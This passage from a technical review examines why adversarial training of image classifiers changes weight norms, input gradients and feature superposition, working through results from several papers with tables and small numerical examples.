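The comparison of the two clean gaps is also flawed, because a bound on a clean gap should use the margin on clean images, but the W for adversarially trained networks uses the smaller margin on attacked images. The difference in W relevant to lost clean accuracy is therefore smaller than the difference in the published ratios.

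A larger bound does not reliably mean lower test accuracy. The bound grows with network width, and Xiao and colleagues note that larger models naturally have larger norms. But when Pang and colleagues doubled the width of an adversarially trained wide residual network, its clean accuracy rose from 86.07% to 86.97% and its accuracy under PGD attack from 56.60% to 57.57%.

### Shrinking the norms with weight decay

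All this evidence is correlational, since adversarial training changes many things besides the norms. Varying weight decay is a more direct test because it changes the norms while the attack stays the same. Xiao and colleagues found that adding weight decay to adversarial training reduced both the product of norms and the robust gap in the 16- and 19-layer networks.

They then tried weight decay values from 0.001 to 0.009, 2 to 18 times their usual setting. As weight decay increased, the norms fell steadily and the error on attacked training images rose. The robust gap was smallest for values between 0.003 and 0.007. From 0.006 upward the margin was negative, which means the network misclassified at least 5% of the attacked training images. At 0.009 the training and test errors were both 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes. The main text gives 0.01 as the value at which this complete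 failure occurs.

A smaller gap does not guarantee better accuracy, since a network that guesses has no gap. Xiao and colleagues usually used a setting of 0.0005 because it gave the best robust accuracy. Beyond that value, reducing the norms further made the network less accurate under attack, even as the gap shrank.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, found the same trade-off in a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. The network overfitted to the attacked training images when weight decay was low and could not fit them well enough when it was high. The best of the 17 values they tried was 0.00089, and some robust overfitting remained at that value. In a separate experiment with standard training on CIFAR-100, they compared two networks with weight norms of 14.4 and 17.9. The gap between training and test accuracy was 12.1 points in the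 first network and 15.3 in the second, but their test accuracies were 83.21% and 83.23%, so the smaller gap came entirely from a worse fit to the training images.

Xiao and colleagues also report that the smallest "weight norm" in their sweep was 6.01 × 10¹², at a weight decay of 0.004, compared with 1.90 × 10¹² for standard training. These figures are almost certainly products of the layers' norms divided by the margin, because the undivided norms kept falling beyond 0.004. So the ratio was about three times as large with adversarial training as with standard training, despite eight times the usual weight decay. The difference per layer may still be small, since a 6% increase in every layer's norm triples the product in a 19-layer network.

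### Whether attacked examples require large weights

Xiao and colleagues hypothesize that the norms are larger because networks with small norms can't fit the attacked training examples, so training has to move to solutions with large norms, which generalize worse. They say that confirming this would take much larger experiments.

A linear classifier shows how such a requirement could arise. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, write the score for the correct label as ‖w‖₂ × d, where d is the example's distance from the decision boundary, negative if the example is on the wrong side. An ℓ2 attack of size ε lowers the score to ‖w‖₂ × (d − ε). The attack shifts the data towards the boundary, while weight decay rescales the scores.

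If d is 2, a weight norm of 3 gives a score of 6. An attack with ε = 0.5 reduces the effective distance to 1.5, so the same score requires a norm of 4. For an example closer to the boundary than ε, the attacked score is negative, and a larger norm makes it more negative. Adversarial training therefore favours larger weights when the model can classify most attacked examples correctly, and smaller weights when it can't. The theory for linearly separable data makes a similar distinction between weights that grow forever and weights that settle at a finite size.

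Galloway and colleagues observed the second case in logistic regression on handwritten 3s and 7s, with ℓ∞ attacks and ε = 0.25. The ℓ1 norm of the weights fell throughout adversarial training. The final model had about 96% accuracy on clean images and 71% under FGSM, so it still misclassified many attacked images. The VGG networks fit nearly all their attacked training images, which puts them in the first case. This difference could explain why the weights shrank in some small models while the VGG networks had larger norms.

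The same reasoning doesn't show that a deep network needs large norms. Ghiasi and colleagues provide evidence that it often doesn't, using a method that changes the strength of weight decay at every training step. If ∇w is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, the method sets weight decay to

$$\lambda_t=\lambda_{\text{awd}}\,\frac{\|\nabla w_t\|}{\|w_t\|}$$

and smooths it slightly between steps. With λ_awd = 0.022 and a weight norm of 10, a gradient of norm 2 gives a weight decay of 0.0044, and a gradient of norm 0.2 gives 0.00044. The shrinking step therefore stays in proportion to the step that lowers the loss. This removes the imbalance between a fixed weight decay and the high loss on attacked images.

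The table compares the best fixed setting with the best adaptive one, with the fixed result first. The weight norm is the ℓ2 norm of all the weights together, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255. The last column is the cross-entropy on the attacked training images, calculated by subtracting the weight penalty from the reported total training loss.

| Dataset | Weight norm | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training loss |
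|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.6 → 7.1 | 84.31% → 87.08% | 45.19% → 50.03% | 0.02 → 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.3 → 13.4 | 60.15% → 61.39% | 22.53% → 27.15% | 0.01 → 1.47 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 25.6 → 15.0 | 47.87% → 48.46% | 16.73% → 19.74% | 2.87 → 2.56 |
| SVHN | 102.1 → 5.4 | 92.04% → 93.04% | 44.16% → 47.10% | 1.02 → 1.15 |

On SVHN, a network with a norm 19 times smaller fit the attacked images almost as well. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the network with the smaller norm fit them better. Large norms were not necessary in these cases. CIFAR-100 was the only dataset where the network with the smaller norm fit them much worse, as the hypothesis predicts.

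These residual networks use batch normalization, so their norms do little to restrict what they can compute. The hypothesis could still be true for networks without normalization. Because of the normalization, the smaller norms are also unlikely to be the direct cause of the higher accuracy. Adaptive weight decay also changes at what point in training the weights shrink, and smaller weights in front of a normalization layer learn faster. Either effect could reduce overfitting.

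### What weight decay does for clean accuracy

If larger norms caused the loss of clean accuracy, stronger weight decay should recover some of it. Experiments by Pang and colleagues suggest that it recovers little. Raising weight decay fivefold made their networks much more robust but increased clean accuracy by less than a percentage point, even in a network twice as wide. Weight decay also had fairly little effect on clean accuracy in standard training.

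Pang and colleagues also cut the learning rate early, before the networks had begun to overfit, and a weight decay of 0.0005 still gave the most robust network. The gain in robustness therefore did not come only from less overfitting late in training. Their plots of the decision boundary around test images show larger margins at this setting, so weight decay seems to move the boundary away from the images without changing many of the labels the network gives to clean images.

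Ghiasi and colleagues achieved a larger gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 2.8 points, which shows that part of the lost accuracy depends on how weight decay works during training. But on the Flowers dataset, the adaptive method lowered clean accuracy slightly, from 90.98% to 90.39%, while raising robust accuracy by almost 7 points.

Weight decay can also partly replace adversarial training in simple models. In the task with 3s and 7s, an earlier logistic regression had 1.6% clean error and 99% error under FGSM. Galloway and colleagues used an ℓ2 penalty and set the starting weights to the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. This lowered the FGSM error to 59% but raised the clean error to 4%. The starting weights alone achieved nearly all of the reduction in FGSM error, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. A model trained from random weights with a much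 stronger ℓ2 penalty reached 64% FGSM error with the same 4% clean error.

Adversarial training gave a much lower FGSM error of 29%, but it left few nonzero weights, and an attacker could fool the model by changing a few well-chosen pixels. The model with the ℓ2 penalty was reasonably robust to both attacks. Galloway and colleagues prefer weight decay for this reason, although their comparison depends on including attacks that the adversarially trained model never saw in training.

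### Correlations between weights

Norms measure the size of the weights but not how they vary together, which *S2O* adds to a PAC-Bayes bound. Earlier bounds of this kind assume that the random noise added to each weight is independent, while *S2O* allows correlated noise and describes the correlations in each layer with a matrix R.

For two weights whose noise has correlation r, the matrix R has ones on its diagonal and r elsewhere. Its determinant is 1 − r², which falls to 0.19 at r = 0.9, and its spectral norm is 1 + |r|. The bound tightens when the determinant rises and the spectral norms of related matrices fall, so it is tightest at r = 0. The training method in *S2O* penalizes the squared Frobenius norm of R, which here is 2 + 2r² and is also smallest at r = 0.

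Because weights can vary more along directions in which the loss is flat, *S2O* estimates R from the curvature of the loss rather than from correlations between the trained weights themselves. To reduce computation, it uses only the part of the curvature that depends on the previous layer's outputs. It computes the average products of those outputs, inverts the resulting matrix, rescales it to have ones on the diagonal, and penalizes its entries on both clean and attacked images.

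In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to adversarial training reduced the estimated correlations. *S2O* also reports better robustness across several datasets and architectures. But the measurements compare adversarial training with and without the penalty, so they don't show whether adversarial training itself strengthens or weakens the correlations relative to standard training.

The bound in *S2O* also uses the norms differently from the bound that Xiao and colleagues proved. It multiplies the layers' spectral norms and uses the Frobenius norms only in a sum of ratios. The choice of norm can greatly change the product. A layer whose 100 singular values all equal 1 has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 10. For 19 such layers, the product of the spectral norms is 1, while the product of the Frobenius norms is 10¹⁹.

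Adversarial training could therefore raise the product of Frobenius norms by making filters more varied, without increasing the maximum amount any layer can stretch its input. Gavrikov and Keuper found more varied filters in robust models on CIFAR-10. Measuring the spectral norms of the VGG networks would show whether their layers stretch inputs more strongly or only in more directions.

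## Input gradients that shrink when the weights do not

Xiao and colleagues' adversarially trained VGG networks had larger weight norms than the standard ones but were harder to fool. This is possible because an attack acts on the whole network, and layers with large weights can partly cancel one another. The input gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to the input, measures how strongly the whole network responds to a small change.

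### How weights and gradients come apart

In a linear model w·x + b, the input gradient is w at every input, so making the weights smaller or sparser makes the gradient smaller or sparser too. In a deep network, the gradient depends on how the layers combine.

For example, a network might have two inputs and two hidden ReLU units, each with incoming weights (10, 0), and output the first unit's activation minus 0.9 times the second's. When x₁ is positive, the network computes 10x₁ − 9x₁ = x₁, so its input gradient is only (1, 0). When x₁ is negative, both units output 0 and the gradient is (0, 0).

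A network with one hidden unit, incoming weights (1, 0) and an output weight of 1 computes exactly the same function as the two-unit network. The product of the layers' norms is 1 for the one-unit network and about 19 for the two-unit network, whether the norms are Frobenius or spectral. This product stays the same when one layer is scaled up and the next is scaled down by the same factor, but it doesn't account for cancellation.

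If the second output weight were −1, the output would be zero for every input, no matter how large the hidden weights were. Liang and Huang (2020) proved in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* that the norms of all the layers in a ReLU network can be arbitrarily large while its output never changes.

A network can also have sparse input gradients without sparse weights. If two hidden units have incoming weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the output adds them, the network computes 2x₁ wherever both units are on. The input gradient there is (2, 0), although none of the weights is near zero.

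For a ReLU network with L layers, the derivatives of all the outputs with respect to all the inputs form a matrix called the Jacobian:

$$J(x)=W_L\,D_{L-1}(x)\,W_{L-1}\cdots D_1(x)\,W_1$$

Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on at input x and a 0 for every unit that is off. The spectral norm of J(x) is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms. It can be much smaller if some units are off, or if the directions one layer stretches most are not the ones the next layer stretches most.

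Liang and Huang trained four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of adversarial training. The layers' norms, measured by the largest row sum, were similar to or larger than those of standard networks. Liang and Huang also tried to make standard networks robust by shrinking these norms with weight decay and three other methods. At its strongest setting, every method lowered robust accuracy in every architecture, even against a weak ℓ∞ attack with ε = 1/255. Some milder settings helped, but with ε = 4/255 robust accuracy was close to zero for all of them. If the networks used batch normalization, as these architectures often do, shrinking a layer's weights may have barely changed its effect on the output.

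### The Jacobian near the data

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in several ways, including adversarial training and training with penalties. They chose the strength of each penalty so that clean accuracy roughly matched that of adversarial training. They then computed the singular values of the Jacobian from the input to the last hidden layer, at 200 test images and their attacked versions.

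| Training | Clean accuracy | Singular values of the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.5% | Large |
| Adversarial (ℓ2, ε = 1.75) | 83.6% | Much smaller |
| Penalty on the Jacobian's spectral norm at the training images | 84.6% | Much smaller |
| Penalty on every layer's spectral norm | 81.5% | Almost the same as standard |

The network with the Jacobian penalty was as robust as the adversarially trained one. The penalty on the layers' norms lowered clean accuracy by 12 points but added little robustness.

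Roth and colleagues explain the difference by where each method acts. A good robust classifier is nearly flat around the images of each class and changes steeply between classes. A penalty on the layers' norms limits the slope everywhere, including between classes, where a steep slope does no harm. Adversarial training flattens the function only near the data. Consistent with this, adversarial training made ReLUs less likely to switch on or off when Roth and colleagues added noise near test images, but not when they added it at random points far from any image. The network also used batch normalization, which may have weakened the penalty.

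### When adversarial training equals a penalty on the Jacobian

If the Jacobian is constant within the attack radius, a perturbation δ changes the outputs by J(x)δ. For an attack limited in the ℓp norm, the largest change, measured in the ℓq norm, is ε times the operator norm

$$\|J(x)\|_{p,q}=\max_{\|v\|_p=1}\|J(x)\,v\|_q$$

When p and q are both 2, this is the largest singular value of J. The power method is a standard way to compute it. It starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by J and then by the transpose of J. Each round brings the vector closer to the direction that J stretches most. PGD does something very similar, because its forward pass computes how the perturbation changes the outputs and its backward pass multiplies by the transpose of J.

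Roth and colleagues proved that adversarial training is equivalent to adding a penalty proportional to ε‖J(x)‖ₚ,q to the ordinary loss if three conditions hold:

- No ReLU switches on or off anywhere within the attack radius, so the Jacobian is constant there.
- PGD's step size tends to infinity, so each step depends only on the current gradient and ends at the edge of the allowed region.
- The attacker maximizes the ℓq distance between the network's class scores on the clean and attacked inputs, and training adds this distance to the clean loss. Both p and q must be 1, 2 or ∞.

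The two-unit network shows why the first condition matters. At x = (2, 0), an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.5 can change the output by at most 0.5, which is exactly ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. At x = (−0.2, 0), the gradient and the penalty are both zero, but the attacker can still raise x₁ to 0.3, which turns both units on and increases the output from 0 to 0.3.

Ordinary adversarial training doesn't meet the third condition, because it uses the cross-entropy loss on attacked examples. In practice, it still closely matched the Jacobian penalty. Roth and colleagues trained their adversarial networks with cross-entropy, and the networks' Jacobians stayed nearly constant out to the training radius. In a wide residual network, clean accuracy was 91.8% with adversarial training and 91.3% with the Jacobian penalty, and robustness was similar.

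### Penalizing the gradient directly

Adversarial training shrinks the gradient by different amounts depending on what researchers measure. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) found that adversarial training reduced the norm of the Jacobian by at most a factor of three on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) compared the gradient of the loss in public ImageNet models. Its average ℓ1 norm was 3,013 in a standard ResNet-50 and 57 in a robust one. For Swin transformers, the figures were 3,892 and 37.

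Both measures share the scaling problem that affects weight norms. Galloway and colleagues point out that multiplying a network's outputs by a constant changes its sensitivity without changing any prediction. The gradient of the loss also depends on the network's confidence. On the 0.25% of images where the attack on the standard ResNet-50 failed, the network's gradient norm averaged 0.03, far below the robust model's average. The network was probably so confident on these images that its loss was almost flat.

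Training directly for small gradients is a better test of whether they cause robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer on clean images only, with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient. In a separate experiment, they did not constrain the gradient's size but rewarded the network for concentrating its gradients on each image's edges. Robust accuracy in the table is measured under AutoAttack with ε = 4/255.

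| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% |
| Gradients aligned with edges | 76.8% | 35.0% |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 56.1% |

The gradient penalty achieved over 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training and lowered clean accuracy by about as much. Much of the drop in clean accuracy may therefore come from making the network less sensitive near the data, whether or not training uses attacked images. But aligning gradients with edges lowered clean accuracy slightly more and gave much less robustness, so clean accuracy can fall for other reasons too.

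The transformer's results suggest that relying on a single backward pass limits an input-gradient penalty less than Roth and colleagues thought. They had argued that such a penalty could not protect against iterative attacks, because a single backward pass rarely finds the direction that the Jacobian stretches most. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the activation function mattered far more. In a ResNet-50, the gradient penalty gave 6.8% robust accuracy with ReLUs and 30.0% with GELUs, which are smooth. Adversarial training gave 31.6% with ReLUs and 32.6% with GELUs. A ReLU network's gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, which makes a penalty on that gradient hard to minimize by gradient descent.

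### Sparse attributions without sparse weights

Chalasani and colleagues also used Integrated Gradients on image networks. In a deep network, the method averages the input gradient along a straight line from the baseline image to the actual image, then multiplies each pixel's average by that pixel's change. An ℓ1 penalty had almost matched adversarial training in their one-layer models, but adversarial training did much better in image networks. The table shows the average increase in the Gini index of the attributions and the loss of clean accuracy, both relative to standard training.

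| Dataset | Training | Increase in Gini index | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adversarial, ε = 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.8 |
| | ℓ1 penalty | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 0.06 | 4.7 |
| | ℓ1 penalty | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, ε = 1/255 | 0.081 | 0.57 |
| | ℓ1 penalty | 0.022 | 1.51 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave sparser attributions than the penalty in the table and lost less accuracy. On the other two datasets it lost slightly more. Chalasani and colleagues varied ε and the strength of the penalty, and found that adversarial training gave sparser attributions at comparable accuracy. DeepSHAP, another attribution method, gave similar results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

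As with the mushroom data, the increase on MNIST looks small partly because most inputs are zero, so the attributions are sparse to begin with.

Chalasani and colleagues conclude that sparse attributions in deep networks do not necessarily come from sparse weights. They did not report how sparse the weights were, but their conclusion fits Gavrikov and Keuper's finding that robust CIFAR-10 models have fewer near-zero filters. An ℓ1 penalty acts on each weight separately, but the gradient can be sparse because large weights cancel, as in the network with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1).

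### A theory of sparse gradients

Lunk and colleagues offer an explanation for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes, labelled 0 and 1. Their training objective is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Delta_\varepsilon(x_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j\big(a_j^2+\|w_j\|_2^2\big)$$

The first term is the loss on clean examples. In the second, Δε(xᵢ) is the furthest an attacker with radius ε can push the output in the wrong direction. The third is weight decay, where wⱼ holds the incoming weights of hidden unit j and aⱼ is its output weight.

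Ordinary adversarial training minimizes the loss after the attack, while the new objective adds the change in output to the clean loss. Suppose an example with label 1 has an output of 3, and an attack can lower it to 2. The logistic loss rises from 0.049 to 0.127, so the example contributes 0.127 to ordinary adversarial training and 0.049 + 1 = 1.049 to the new objective. Ordinary adversarial training therefore penalizes examples that the network already classifies confidently much less. The two objectives are the same for the loss |f(x) − y| if outputs stay between 0 and 1. If every output is exactly 0 or 1, this loss counts errors.

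The theorem describes what happens as the number of examples n and the number of hidden units grow while ε and λ shrink towards zero. The radius must shrink slowly enough, and λ/ε must approach a positive constant α. For example, the network can have n hidden units, with ε and λ both equal to n^(−1/3). The networks that minimize the objective then have a subsequence that converges to a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it minimizes

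$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_*\,d\mu(x)+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

The first term is the dual norm of the input gradient (ℓ1 for ℓ∞ attacks), averaged over the data. The second, the Barron semi-norm, measures the complexity of f as the lowest weight-decay penalty among networks of any width that compute f. The two-unit network from the start of this section has a weight-decay penalty of 100.9, and the equivalent one-unit network has a penalty of 1. Both have a Barron semi-norm of 1 because they compute the same function.

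For a linear classifier and ℓ∞ attacks, the expression becomes ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂. This has the same form as the mixed norm Li and colleagues found for linear classifiers trained on separable data. In a network, the ℓ1 term favours functions that are flat at most data points and, where they change, depend on only a few input coordinates.

The theory doesn't predict large weights alongside small gradients, since weight decay would remove a wasteful pair of units like the one in the example. In Lunk and colleagues' experiments with two-dimensional data, the weight-decay penalty and the average gradient norm were both orders of magnitude lower with the new objective than with standard training. But the standard networks were trained without weight decay, so the attack may not have caused the difference in weights.

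In the same data, the labels in a central square were random, so every decision boundary through the square was equally accurate. Standard training gave a jagged boundary, ℓ2 training gave a roughly diagonal one, and ℓ∞ training gave one with parts parallel to the axes, where only one coordinate affects the prediction.

The ℓ1 term may not fully explain the parallel parts. The penalty on a boundary is its length times the dual norm of a unit vector perpendicular to it, and for ℓ∞ attacks the dual norm is ℓ1. If the data are evenly spread and the boundary joins opposite corners of a square with sides of 1, a diagonal has a penalty of √2 × √2 = 2. A path made of one horizontal and one vertical segment also has a penalty of 2. With the ℓ2 norm, the diagonal has the lower penalty, 1.41 against 2. For ℓ∞ attacks, something else must break the tie, perhaps the complexity term or the training process.

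The theorem also assumes that data can occur anywhere in the input region, which is unrealistic for photographs, and that training finds the best network or one very close to it. It doesn't cover deep networks or a fixed attack radius.

### Sparser gradients with little loss of accuracy

Lunk and colleagues tested the prediction on networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 units, trained to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. The Hoyer sparsity of the input gradients was about 0.12 after standard training, with or without weight decay. It was 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the new objective.

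They then trained a ResNet-18 on all ten CIFAR-10 classes with ordinary adversarial training. At small perturbation radii ε, its clean accuracy was comparable to that of a model with standard training, but its input gradients were sparser and had a much lower ℓ1 norm. The gradients became sparser as ε increased. Public ResNet-50 models for ImageNet showed the same pattern, although few of their gradient values were exactly zero.

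The control experiments measured Hoyer sparsity, which does not depend on the overall size of the gradients. Changing the strength of weight decay in standard training had little effect on Hoyer sparsity. Training against ℓ2 attacks changed the ℓ1 norm of the gradients, but their Hoyer sparsity stayed about the same or fell as ε grew. The increase in sparsity therefore seems specific to ℓ∞ attacks, as the theory predicts.

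The results at small radii suggest that sparse gradients by themselves reduce accuracy only slightly. Chalasani and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained with ε = 1/255, lost only 0.57 points of accuracy. At larger radii, gradients become sparser as accuracy falls, but the larger attack could cause both.

If the sparsity comes from an ℓ1 penalty on the gradient, imposing that penalty directly should produce about as much sparsity as adversarial training does. But Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the adversarially trained transformer's gradients had more extremely small values than those of the transformer trained with the gradient penalty, even though their average size was slightly larger. Almost all of the difference was in the green colour channel, and they had no confirmed explanation for it. The difference may not matter much, because it involves values around 10⁻⁹, while the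 average in the robust Swin transformer is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. Comparing the Hoyer sparsity of the two networks' gradients would be a better test.

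## How many features the weights represent

Interpretability researchers call the properties of images that a network's layers represent features. A feature of a photograph might be a curve, a patch of fur or a floppy ear. Sparse input gradients do not show how many features the layers represent. Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Overlapping features are easier to attack, so adversarial training might reduce superposition by making a network represent fewer features. Having fewer features could also explain some of the lost accuracy.

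### A hundred features in twenty dimensions

Most of the evidence comes from a toy autoencoder introduced by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Its input x is a list of feature values, most of them zero. A weight matrix W compresses the list into a shorter vector h, and the same matrix, transposed, expands it again:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$$

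Training makes the reconstruction x′ as close to x as possible. Each column of W is one feature's direction in the hidden layer. A feature is fully represented if its column has length 1 and not represented if its column has length 0.

The smallest example of superposition has two features, one hidden dimension, W = (1, −1) and no bias. The input (1, 0) gives h = 1, and the model reconstructs (1, 0) because the ReLU turns the second output from −1 into 0. The model also reconstructs (0, 1) correctly, but (1, 1) gives h = 0, so the output is (0, 0). The model stores two features in one dimension and fails only when both are present, which rarely happens if the features are rare. Elhage and colleagues found that superposition increases as features become sparser.

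The dot product of two columns measures interference, the amount by which one feature changes another's output before the bias and the ReLU. In the example it is −1, which is harmless when only one feature is present because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Positive interference is more harmful, although a negative bias can suppress small amounts of it.

The squared length of a feature's column in W is near 1 if the model stores the feature and near 0 otherwise, so the squared Frobenius norm of W roughly counts the stored features. Dividing this count by the number of hidden dimensions gives the features per dimension. Later studies use a version with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, where a model that stores every feature has 5 features per dimension.

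Without superposition, only a feature's own input affects its output, so an ℓ2 attack of size ε can change that output by at most ε. If W has 100 columns of length 1 spread evenly over 20 dimensions, each row of WᵀW has length √5, so the same attack can change an output by up to 2.24ε before the bias and the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy models with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. The models' vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

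*Toy Models of Superposition* predicted that robust models would perform worse because they would have to give up superposition and represent fewer features. In a brief experiment, adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks whose norm was 80% of the input's.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes classifiers vulnerable to attack. In small linear networks with as many hidden dimensions as classes, the class directions did not overlap, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With a fixed number of hidden dimensions, robust accuracy fell as the number of classes grew. Superposition is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable, but other causes could be as important in practice.

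They also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the class scores. When this layer had two dimensions, the overlaps between class directions had a correlation of 0.89 with the attacks' side effects on other classes. At ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. However, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the transformers' robustness stayed low at every width. Removing most of the overlap in the last layer is therefore not enough to make an image network robust.

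### Adversarial training in the toy model

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 toy models whose features were active between 10% and 100% of the time. They then adversarially trained models over the same range, using an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs, with attacks limited to an ℓ2 radius of 10% of the input's norm. At a given sparsity, adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. In one pair of models they examined closely, average interference was about twice as high after standard training as after adversarial training.

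The squared Frobenius norm of W therefore fell, whereas Xiao and colleagues' VGG networks had larger norms after adversarial training. But a smaller norm does not necessarily mean that the weights represent fewer features. If all 100 columns shrink from length 1 to length 0.9, the squared norm falls from 100 to 81, the same drop as removing 19 of the original columns would cause. Adversarial training favors shorter columns because they pass on less of the perturbation.

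Outside the toy model, smaller weights can even come with more interference. Stevinson and colleagues raised weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 in transformers without a narrow layer. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance in the representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between class overlaps and attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Superposition, the number of features per dimension, doesn't fully determine robustness in the toy model. Adversarially trained models were often more robust than their superposition would lead one to expect, and models that stored features in opposite pairs, like (1, −1), were unusually robust. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

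One argument is that if superposition is a main cause of adversarial examples, a robust model must give up some of its capacity. Some loss of accuracy would then be unavoidable in a network of fixed size. The toy model can't show how large the loss would be for a classifier, because it reconstructs its input instead of predicting labels.

### Sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18

Nobody has a list of the features in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis estimated them by training sparse autoencoders to reconstruct the layers' activity. They used public ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 radii of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With 8, 16 or 32 features active, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, because features that overlap less should be easier to separate, and they could think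 of no other explanation.

Shi and colleagues object that other causes of lower reconstruction error remain untested. One plausible cause is redundancy, which Nanda and colleagues found in a robust ResNet-50. Redundant activity varies in fewer ways, so it is easier to reconstruct from eight features, whether or not the features overlap less.

Gorton and Lewis also found that attacked images activated more features. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under the weaker FGSM attack. An attack through interference should have this effect, but other unusual images might too, so random noise of the same size would be a useful control.

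### Features that are useful but fragile

Superposition doesn't determine which features adversarial training should remove. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer an answer based on how features relate to the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For labels y of +1 and −1, there are three definitions:

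- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive.
- A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation of each input.
- A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can make the average negative.

The weak features that lose their weight in linear classifiers are a simple example of non-robust features. Standard training uses any feature that predicts the label, but adversarial training discourages using non-robust features because an attack turns them into evidence for the wrong label.

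Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features contain real information about the classes. They changed each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. Restricted ImageNet, which appears in the table, groups ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones.

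| Training images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. If every dog is relabelled "cat", the robust features of dogs become associated with the wrong label, so a network that relied on them would do worse than guessing on the test images. The network trained on these labels reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. The random relabelling is slightly less conclusive, because the perturbations can also weakly alter robust features.

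Non-robust features are therefore useful on clean images, and a network of any size should lose some accuracy when it stops using them. The experiment doesn't show how much, because a network whose non-robust features alone give 63.3% accuracy might lose little without them if its robust features classify most of the same images correctly.

Not all attacks depend on such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for adversarial examples that exploit blind spots specific to one set of weights. Fixing those blind spots does not necessarily remove anything useful.

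### Seventy planted features

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by dropping non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store. Elimadi used Gorton and Lewis's toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, at four sparsity levels from 0.78 to 0.90, and counted a feature as dropped if its column in the weight matrix was shorter than 0.01. At all four levels, adversarial training gave a smaller squared Frobenius norm and dropped more features than standard training.

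Elimadi reports that superposition and "representational power" fall together, but they must, because the paper defines representational power as the squared Frobenius norm and superposition as that number divided by 20. The count of dropped features is separate evidence, but the threshold for counting a feature as stored is very low. A column of length 0.02 counts even though it passes on only 0.02², or 0.04%, of its feature's value. Elimadi also chose the four sparsity levels because the effect is clear there. At 0.7 and below, both kinds of training dropped most features, and at 0.98 and above, neither dropped any.

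In a second experiment, Elimadi multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 and called them robust, then multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every sparsity level, while the standard model dropped none at sparsity levels of 0.88 and 0.90.

The scaling of the features makes the exact match almost inevitable. Squared error grows with the square of a feature's size, so losing a large feature adds (6.0/0.2)² = 900 times as much error as losing a small one. Together, the 70 small features contribute about 0.26% of the average squared norm of the input, so dropping them all barely affects the clean loss.

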